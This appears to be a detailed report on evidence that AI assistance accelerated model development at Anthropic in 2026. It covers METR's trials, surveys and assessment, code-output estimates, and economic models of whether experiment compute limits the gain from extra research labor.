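METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but by February 2026 it no longer trusted the method. METR (2026) reported that many more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, a trial will understate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably tell how long each task took. The raw results showed some signs of a speed-up. METR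 thought developers probably gained more from AI than they had a year earlier, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

Surveys can estimate how much AI helps without asking anyone to work without it. In METR's spring 2026 survey, the typical respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected AI to make it 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. The March 2025 estimate covers roughly the same period as the trial that found a slowdown. The two could both be right, because they covered different people doing different work, but a gain recalled a year later is weak evidence by itself. METR's own staff gave lower estimates, which was one reason METR doubted that the gains were as large as respondents reported.

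### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's figure of a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview was also based on staff estimates. Greenblatt, who doubted the figure, asked in an article for Redwood Research how far it represented Anthropic's own view. Anthropic had said that it took the result seriously and that the result was consistent with its experience of the model, but that doesn't show what employees thought they were estimating.

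By October 2026, the staff estimate had risen to about 12 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was an average from informal polls on the company's chat system, where employees used emoji reactions to vote on how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Employees could also finish their own tasks 12 times as fast while the company still waits just as long for its training runs.

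METR had already criticized an employee survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. The survey was part of Anthropic's evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents, poorly framed questions and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

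A survey like that one could easily miss a real speed-up. Its main purpose was to find out whether AI could replace researchers, and METR pointed out that AI might accelerate research substantially long before it could replace them. Staff surveys can therefore err in either direction, depending on what the company asks and why.

### What the rise in code output implies

Records of what employees produce avoid some of these problems. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Individual employees also produced more as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase did not come only from hiring better people.

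Human attention limited what the company could get from the extra labor. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many employees responded by building tools to keep track of their agents, which was useful but took time away from the research or sales the agents were supposed to support.

The best-known output figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers contributed 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the labor uplift implied by the figure.

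With coding at half of researchers' time, a Cobb-Douglas function gives a labor uplift of about 2.8. That function fixes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as reading results and planning experiments. Nobody knows how well it can in AI research, so Kwa repeated the calculation with the more general CES formula. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, two equations connect the quantities:

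$$U = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,s^{\sigma-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

$$M = s^{\sigma}\,U^{1-\sigma}$$

*U* is the labor uplift, *s* is how many times faster researchers write code, and *M* is how many times as much code they end up with, which is 8 here. The symbol σ measures how easily code can substitute for other work. As σ approaches 1, the first equation becomes the Cobb-Douglas function and *U* is the square root of *s*. Solving the equations for three values of σ gives very similar uplifts:

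| How well code substitutes for other work | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time spent coding | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| Well (σ = 2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If code is a poor substitute for researchers' other work, they will want eight times as much of it only once it takes very little time to write. They then spend most of their week on other things, and that freed time provides much of the gain. If code is a good substitute, they shift most of their time into coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much. These two effects nearly cancel, so the overall gain is similar in both cases.

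The result depends much more on the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa chose one half because it was about the middle of people's answers. With the Cobb-Douglas function, a share of 30% would give a labor uplift of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3.

Kwa also had to assume that a line of code was worth as much as before, but AI tends to write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a central value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, which lowers the labor uplift to 2.1. But most of the growth came after the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at that point, and it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times over the next two quarters. Kwa thought the newer models were not much wordier, so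 longer code could explain little of the later rise.

People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as an extra chart or a small tool for one person. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The labor uplift would then be about 1.6.

Kwa's central estimate was a labor uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagreed, and Rush thought a single measure could not support such a firm conclusion. The calculation leaves out any help AI gives with choosing experiments or interpreting results, so the full labor uplift could be higher. By Greenblatt's April conversion, an uplift of 2.5 makes overall AI progress about 1.4 times as fast.

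### A trial in which everyone has AI

Because some developers won't work without AI, METR has since tested a study design that gives every participant a randomly assigned AI model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot study, in which each participant had eight hours of working time with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They all worked on the same task, speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model.

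People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone worked on the same problem, so nobody could inflate the result by choosing tasks that AI does well. Participants also didn't have to estimate their own speed.

The 1.8 figure compares two models, so it is not a labor uplift. Opus 4.6 was already a strong engineer, and a person with no AI would probably have been slower than either group, so the gain over working without AI was probably larger than 1.8 on this task. The gain could well be smaller on most research, because AI is best suited to work like this, where a computer can measure how fast a program runs within minutes. Even a large gain on such work might make little difference to the company's models if researchers spend most of their time waiting for expensive experiments.

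### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied this question at Anthropic by measuring how fast the company's models were improving. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with its employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not try out the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

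The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the best model's score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Mowshowitz reports that an earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at about 1.7, and that adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. Those models also made a lasting change of pace look more likely. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, because a model can help with research well before its public release.

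The confidence interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not in the assumptions METR made to turn those scores into a measure of ability. METR had to make assumptions about how hard the test problems are and how their difficulty is spread. Other reasonable assumptions gave accelerations for Anthropic ranging from 1.1, which is almost none, to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

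When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make a shared index a poor measure of its progress.

Every version of the estimate has two further problems. Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make a normal pace afterward look like an acceleration. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks with gradable answers, and fewer of these tasks are still hard for the strongest models. Progress on open-ended research could be slower than progress on the index.

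Most but not all of METR's team supported its central estimate of a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The estimate compares Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The team based it on more than the index, but readers cannot check the other evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic explained that the redacted information could help other developers speed up.

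METR kept control of its conclusions and could still say where a redaction affected them. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, received before or during the work, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's contribution. The published evidence on its own supports an acceleration by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. Accepting 2 as the most likely figure requires giving some weight to METR's judgment of the evidence it could not publish.

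### What Anthropic had said in August

Anthropic had been a little more cautious in its August 2026 risk report, saying that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models.

METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the version's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

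METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

Cotra also thought Anthropic had already met a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public safety commitments. Anthropic meets the threshold once its overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Shortly before METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this standard. Whether it already has is less certain than METR's central estimate makes it appear, because METR compared the current pace with an average over nineteen months. If Anthropic's progress was slow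 in those months, its current pace could be double the average but less than double the fastest earlier rate.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 it attributed most of the increase to AI, guessing AI's share at about 80%.

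The increase over the old pace is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI therefore added about 72% to the pace of progress, for an overall speed-up of about 1.7:

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) = 1.72$$

Dividing the gain proportionally instead gives a speed-up of 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. With the same 80% share, the speed-up would be 1.3 if the pace had risen only 1.4 times, and between 1.4 and 2.4 across the confidence interval. These figures describe AI's contribution since October 2025. AI already helped a little before then, so the speed-up over having no AI at all would be slightly larger.

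Even the low end is a large effect, but the evidence for the 80% is weaker than the evidence for the acceleration. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff had seen early signs of such contributions. Most of AI's effect was therefore on how much people could get done.

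Around mid-2024, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index started rising about twice as fast. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun that year, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed that reasoning models were the cause instead. Companies make these by using large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model to work through problems step by step. Most of the change came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but they had one of about the same size in late 2025.

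On this account, Anthropic benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Nobody thought coding agents had caused OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not good enough in 2024. Epoch AI also found that capabilities had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, and identified reasoning models as the apparent cause.

This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, but conflicts with its view of what was driving progress a year later. A pace that stays faster doesn't show whether AI assistance or a new training method caused it, because OpenAI's progress also stayed faster after its change in 2024. If Anthropic's pace kept rising as its models improved, that would be evidence for AI assistance, since one new training method would be more likely to raise the pace once. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so based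 on the public evidence, AI's share could be well below 80%.

### Working backward to labor uplift

If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's overall pace, this took a labor uplift of 4 to 9 at the start and about 10 after several months, according to Cotra's calculations. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Because training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the increase. If software normally accounts for a share *w* of progress, the software speed-up has to be:

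$$\text{software speed-up} = \frac{2 - (1 - w)}{w} = 1 + \frac{1}{w}$$

This is 2.5 if software accounts for two thirds of progress and 3 if it accounts for half. Cotra started from the same figures before allowing for uncertainty.

The labor uplift implied by a given software speed-up depends on experiment compute. Cotra used a Cobb-Douglas function that gives labor and experiment compute equal weight, so if compute stays on its previous trend, the labor uplift must be the square of the software speed-up.

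The later rise to about 10 comes from diminishing returns. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute kept progress steady even as new discoveries became harder to make. Anthropic's human workforce cannot suddenly grow much faster, so AI has to supply the extra labor needed to hold the new pace.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose software efficiency used to double twice a year and now improves 2.5 times as fast. After four months, it has doubled one more time than it would have at the old pace. If each doubling makes further progress a quarter harder, research has to be 1.25 times as productive to maintain the faster pace. Because labor has only half the weight, it has to rise by 1.25 squared, or about 1.56 times. The initial labor uplift was 2.5 squared, or 6.25, so the uplift now needed is 6.25 times 1.56, or about 9.8.

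That is close to Cotra's rough estimate of 10, though Cotra said the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. Other assumptions give very different answers. If each doubling made further progress twice as hard, the uplift would have to reach 25 after the same four months. If the AI-caused speed-up starts at 1.72, as METR's figures suggest, the initial labor uplift is about 4 to 6 instead of 6 to 9.

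Cotra noted that 10 was surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement only weakly supports her figure, given how employees answered those polls. A labor uplift of 10 is also much higher than the earlier estimates. In April, Greenblatt guessed 1.55, and Kwa estimated about 2.5 from code output in the second quarter. Anthropic had stronger models by October, and Kwa did not count help with work other than coding, but a rise from 2.5 to 10 in a few months would be remarkable. A smaller uplift could still explain the acceleration if something else was also helping the researchers.

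### Whether extra research compute explains the gain

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the missing help came from more chips for research. If AI lets researchers produce and code many more ideas, they have more good experiments waiting to run, so each additional chip becomes more valuable. Anthropic would then have a strong reason to expand its research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in research compute.

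Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's version of the Cobb-Douglas function, with a weight of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on R&D compute. Suppose AI makes labor *K* times as productive and extra chips always cost the same. A company that values progress as much as before will keep adding chips until the next one is no longer worth its price, and in this model that happens when R&D compute has also grown *K* times. Software progress then speeds up by:

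$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

Labor accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that 80% is split in the same proportions, AI's effect on labor accounts for 44% of the acceleration and its effect on compute for 36%. The remaining 20% comes from other causes.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, gives some of the supporting evidence and the objections that Tadepalli considers. One researcher quoted in METR's assessment said coding was no longer a bottleneck and only ideas and compute still were. Another described trying ten ideas at once to see what worked. Ten experiments generally need more chips than one, so these accounts fit Tadepalli's argument. But they don't show that Anthropic gave its researchers all the chips they wanted, and the first suggests it didn't.

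The weakest assumption is that extra chips always cost the same. Anthropic has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and from paying customers, and each further chip probably costs more. Compute would then grow less than labor. The table shows how AI's share changes, counting only growth in R&D compute beyond its earlier trend:

| Doublings of R&D compute for each doubling of labor | AI labor's part of the joint gain | AI labor's share of the whole acceleration |
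|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 57% |
| 1 | 55% | 44% |

AI's share falls below half only if R&D compute grew by at least about 0.75 doublings for each doubling of labor. For compute to grow by as little as 0.3 doublings per doubling of labor, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5 times whenever Anthropic doubled its R&D compute, which Tadepalli considers steep. Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips between uses, but Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading AI company did not constantly review how it allocates them.

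The argument shows what a company would want to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what Anthropic did. It also doesn't settle whether AI should get credit for the extra chips. If Anthropic bought them because AI had given it more experiments worth running, then AI caused that part of the acceleration too, and METR's 80% could be right. AI's share falls below half only if we count just the acceleration that came directly from AI's labor. That direct share is important for predicting what happens next, because an acceleration that needs more chips can continue only as fast as the company can get them.

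Cotra and Tadepalli therefore differ on one assumption about experiment compute. Cotra supposes that it kept growing at its old rate, so AI's labor has to account for the whole gain, while Tadepalli supposes that it grew in step with labor. If software supplies two thirds of progress, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve 2.5 times as fast. With Greenblatt's weights, that requires a labor uplift of 5.3 if compute stayed on its old path. If compute grew in step with labor, an uplift of 2.5 is enough, which is also Kwa's estimate. Diminishing returns would raise both required uplifts over time.

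Anthropic has the data to decide between Tadepalli's account and Cotra's. Tadepalli's is right if the company's R&D compute in October 2026 was about 2.5 times what the earlier trend predicted, and Cotra's is right if it was still close to the trend. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through. The company has since begun publishing its own measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how it allocates compute.

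The dispute is about growth, and a snapshot shows only how compute was divided at one moment. To show growth, Anthropic would need to report its R&D compute for each quarter since early 2024, separately from the compute it uses for final training runs and for customers. It could publish each quarter's figure as a multiple of the first quarter's, which would show whether growth had accelerated without revealing how many chips the company has.

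## How far more labor can replace experiment compute

If a company gets ten or a hundred times as much research labor while its experiment compute keeps growing as before, how much faster its software improves depends on whether people and AI can learn more from the same chips. Cotra and Tadepalli disagree about how many extra chips Anthropic's researchers needed to make use of their AI.

### What five researchers expected

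Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the interviews that Kokotajlo and Lifland used to check their estimates for *AI 2027*. In March 2024, five current and former researchers at leading AI companies considered what would happen if 30 copies of each employee, equally skilled but 30 times as fast, did all the work, providing 900 times as much labor. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate chips.

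Each researcher first picked a past project that had taken at least a month and considered how fast the copies would have finished it. The researchers then estimated how long the company would need to make several years of ordinary progress.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Ordinary progress, and the time the copies would need | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5, rising to 3 |
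| 2 | 2 to 10 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps much more | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 10, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3, rising to 5 to 10 |

Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already queued for chips, so more labor would not speed things up enormously. Another could think of many improvements, such as better choices of training data and model design, but the company would still need chips to test each one. The copies could plan, code and analyze an experiment very quickly, but a model that takes a week to train would still take a week.

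The researchers disagreed about how much more the copies could get out of the same chips. Their estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs ranged from 5% to a factor of 5, partly because some counted running an experiment on the wrong question as a bug. Their estimates of the gain from running smaller experiments ranged from 5% to a factor of 10. One researcher thought better allocation of people and chips would speed up a project by 5%, while another said it would make the project 10 to 100 times faster.

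These answers imply that compute limits the speed-up, but they don't establish the limit precisely. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on labor and compute, 900 times the labor would make overall progress 17 times as fast if 55% of progress comes from software. Only Researcher 3 gave a higher figure. The average answer of about 5 corresponds to a ρ of −0.25 in the CES formula, which caps the software speed-up at 16 times. But 30 copies working side by side would duplicate some of each other's work. If they achieved only as much as five or six people, the same answer would correspond to a ρ of about −0.14 and a cap well over 100 times.

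The interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks and thought the group probably expected faster progress than most of the field.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily take the place of labor, a company should respond by buying far more compute per researcher. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly change. Whitfill and Wu used this idea to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage rise in compute per worker when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute:

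$$\ln\!\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\!\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

*K* is research compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is average pay and *r* is the price of computing. The elasticity σ equals 1/(1 − ρ). Compute puts a ceiling on progress only when σ is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024. Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make labor and compute good substitutes. At that value, a company would use six times as much compute per employee if the price of compute halved relative to wages.

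Their second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. It therefore measures how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, by dividing its research compute by the compute it uses to train its best model. The price of such an experiment can rise even as the price of a calculation falls. If a calculation costs half as much but the best model takes five times as many calculations to train, an experiment of that size costs 2.5 times as much. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. People usually spend a larger share on something that is getting more expensive only when they can't easily do without it.

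The second estimate of σ was −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments. The same spending records therefore suggest either that compute doesn't limit progress or that it limits progress almost completely, depending on which estimate is used.

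Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year and final training runs 10%. The size of the ratio doesn't affect the results, but any change in it over time would. A fixed ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

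The first estimate also depends on the method used to calculate the price of computing. A different method gave an elasticity of substitution of 0.89, which corresponds to a ρ of −0.12. That is slightly below zero, which implies a ceiling on how much adding labor alone can speed up progress, and it is within the range of −0.2 to 0 that Forethought considers most likely.

Research from autumn 2026 still relies on these two estimates. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on compute as mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves how much experiment compute limits progress to future research.

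An AI company could measure how far labor can replace compute by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of each, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A doubling is probably too small to be informative. With equal weights on labor and compute, doubling labor makes progress 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 1.38 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, and no manager could tell those apart. For a tenfold increase in labor, the figures are 3.2 and 2.4, so a useful survey would have to cover changes that few managers have experienced.

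### Getting more from the same chips

One reply to the compute objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought points out that if training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. But if experiments are useful only on models near the frontier, this gain disappears. A company with enough research compute for ten full-size training runs still has enough for only ten after its methods improve, although each run now produces a better model. It can run more useful experiments only if it can learn what it needs from models that are no longer close to the frontier.

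Better code also helps, but the gain is limited. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a program already gets half of the possible work out of a chip, improving the program can at most double the output.

Extra labor can replace more compute when experiments are smaller. The researchers Forethought interviewed said that writing the code for a small experiment usually takes longer than running it, so AI engineers could run many more of them. But the results may not carry over to larger models. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

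A company can partly get around this by training a series of small models, seeing how the results change with size, and extrapolating to a large model. If experiments a thousandth of the size are good enough, the company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu include such a factor in their model, but a constant factor doesn't remove the limit. To remove it, AI labor would have to keep finding ways to extrapolate from smaller and smaller fractions of a full-size run.

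Extrapolation from small models has a mixed record. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used it to work out how to divide compute between making a model larger and training it on more data. Their rule gave too little weight to data, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mistake mattered little for small models, but that correcting it made training about 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 scale. Some of the error came from the small size of the models. The rest came from choices, such as which parts of a model to count, that more careful work might have caught without extra chips.

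AI agents have struggled to make steady progress even where experiments are cheap. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many people compete to train quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 in labor for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it suggests that they ran out of good ideas before compute became the problem.

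A company could also shift toward research that needs few chips. One of the interviewed researchers said that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular use, is limited more by talent than by compute. Forethought argues that there are many possible routes to better AI and a company needs only one that avoids the compute limit. This works if the routes are alternatives, but if they are parts of the same product, the neglected part becomes the limit. In an example based on Cunningham and colleagues' model, two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training, so making one free would only halve the total.

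### Why the ceiling depends on the starting point

Greenblatt objected that the usual way of calculating a ceiling on the speedup from extra labor is arbitrary. He imagined a company with as many chips as a real AI company but only one researcher, Bob, who is as capable as a typical employee but thinks at a tenth of the speed. An economist there could give labor and compute equal weight, set ρ to −0.4, and conclude that no amount of extra labor would make progress more than 5.7 times as fast. But a real company with the same chips clearly makes progress far more than 5.7 times as fast as Bob would. The calculation therefore needs further justification before anyone applies it to a real company.

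The formula can describe both companies, but only with different weights. Suppose the real company has 1,000 researchers, so Bob supplies a ten-thousandth as much labor. If equal weights are right for the real company, then with ρ at −0.4, Bob makes progress about 1,900 times as slowly. Labor is so scarce at his company that its weight there is 0.98. His ceiling is about 10,600 times his own pace, which is the same ceiling as before, 5.7 times the real company's pace. Calculating a company's ceiling therefore requires knowing how scarce its labor is relative to its compute.

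Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, argued that equal weights are roughly right for today's companies. They pay very high salaries for good researchers, who keep asking for more chips, so neither input is close to useless. Spending is a more exact guide to the weights, because a company that minimizes its costs will spend on each input in proportion to its weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were around a third of the cost of training models. If the weight on labor is also a third, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.4 falls from 5.7 to 2.8.

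Greenblatt also argued from history that labor and experiment compute are not poor substitutes. By his estimate, the compute available for AI experiments had varied by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, while labor had varied by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. Companies are spending a growing share of their budgets on chips as chips get cheaper. If labor and compute were poor substitutes, labor should have become the bottleneck and that share should be shrinking.

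Davidson found this argument persuasive if the input is raw compute, and said it made him more confident that ρ is above −0.2. He thought it was much weaker if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has probably stayed about the same or fallen slightly. The argument therefore depends on which input is used, the same unsettled assumption that separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

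### Experiments that have to run in sequence

More chips don't always help either, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a line of research needs ten experiments in a row, each with four days of coding and analysis and three days of running. If AI does the coding and analysis instantly, the series takes 30 days instead of 70, which is 2.3 times as fast. Pursuing a hundred other lines at the same time would not produce the tenth result of this one any sooner.

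The only way to go faster is to shorten the runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland propose putting all the company's chips on its most important project, which would shorten an experiment if it can be spread over more chips. This wouldn't help much with the longest runs, which already use a large share of the company's chips. Chan and colleagues note that training a frontier model can take three months or more. A company might avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much this can achieve.

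Davidson raised this problem but doubted that it would stop progress from becoming ten times as fast. If there were such a strict limit, adding scientists to a field would eventually achieve nothing, and he knew of no field where that had happened. He also expected AI to find ways to run experiments faster. But for AI engineers with a one-month task horizon, the limit matters well before a tenfold speed-up. In the example, AI that does only the coding and analysis can make progress at most a little more than twice as fast.

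### Improvements that appear only at large scale

Some of the most important advances in AI would have looked modest in a small experiment. Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by training small models with and without the best-known improvements. Most of the improvements raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and together they raised it by less than a factor of ten.

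The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design for language models, with the transformer, which nearly all current models use. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times the LSTM's efficiency in a small comparison to 77 times at 2017 compute levels and, by extrapolation, 352 times at 2023 levels. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times at 2023 levels. With very little compute, the gain over the same period might have been only 20 times. That is about 4 doublings instead of nearly 12, so well over half of the apparent progress in software depended on larger training runs.

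These numbers are rough. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the values a model learns), and frontier models have many thousands of times more. The study also covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent progress, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds suggestive but inconclusive evidence that it, too, works better at larger scale.

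If the pattern holds, it weakens the case for small experiments. AI engineers could test thousands of ideas on small models and still reject one as important as the transformer because it seemed only slightly better than existing designs, or even worse. Large experiments make such ideas easier to recognize. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. A company with less compute therefore needs more skill to spot a good idea.

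It could also make the overall speed-up smaller. If software improves three times as fast and supplies 55% of progress, overall progress is 2.1 times as fast. Suppose, though, that five eighths of the progress credited to software really comes from larger training runs, and that extra labor can't speed up that part. The share that labor can speed up then falls to about 20%, and overall progress is 1.4 times as fast. This is an extreme case, because faster research could still lead to earlier discovery of the methods that work at large scale.

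Future progress may also need less scale than past progress suggests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers favored methods that work best in large training runs because they knew larger runs were coming. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. Dependence on scale is less of a problem for one-month engineers than for a company whose compute had stopped growing, since larger training runs would keep making new kinds of improvement possible.

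### What the acceleration at Anthropic rules out

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that Anthropic's progress has already contradicted the strongest claims that compute limits AI progress. Those claims imply that speeding up labor alone should make little difference, because the scarcer input sets the pace. In Davidson's reading, progress became about twice as fast when labor sped up, even though compute growth didn't. The more pessimistic interview answers also look too low. Researcher 1 expected 900 times as much labor to make the next three years' worth of progress only 1.5 times as fast, but METR's central figures imply that AI had already made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast with a far smaller increase in labor.

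Davidson thinks a limit could still appear later, which he had always found more plausible. To show why, the table gives the increase in labor needed to double or triple the overall pace of progress if experiment compute stays on its old trend. It assumes that labor and compute have equal weights and that software accounts for 55% of progress.

| ρ | Ceiling on software speed-up | Labor uplift to double overall pace | Labor uplift to triple it |
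|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 8 | 21 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 | 43 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 17 | About 500 |
| −0.6 | 3.2 | 76 | Impossible |
| −1 | 2 | Impossible | Impossible |

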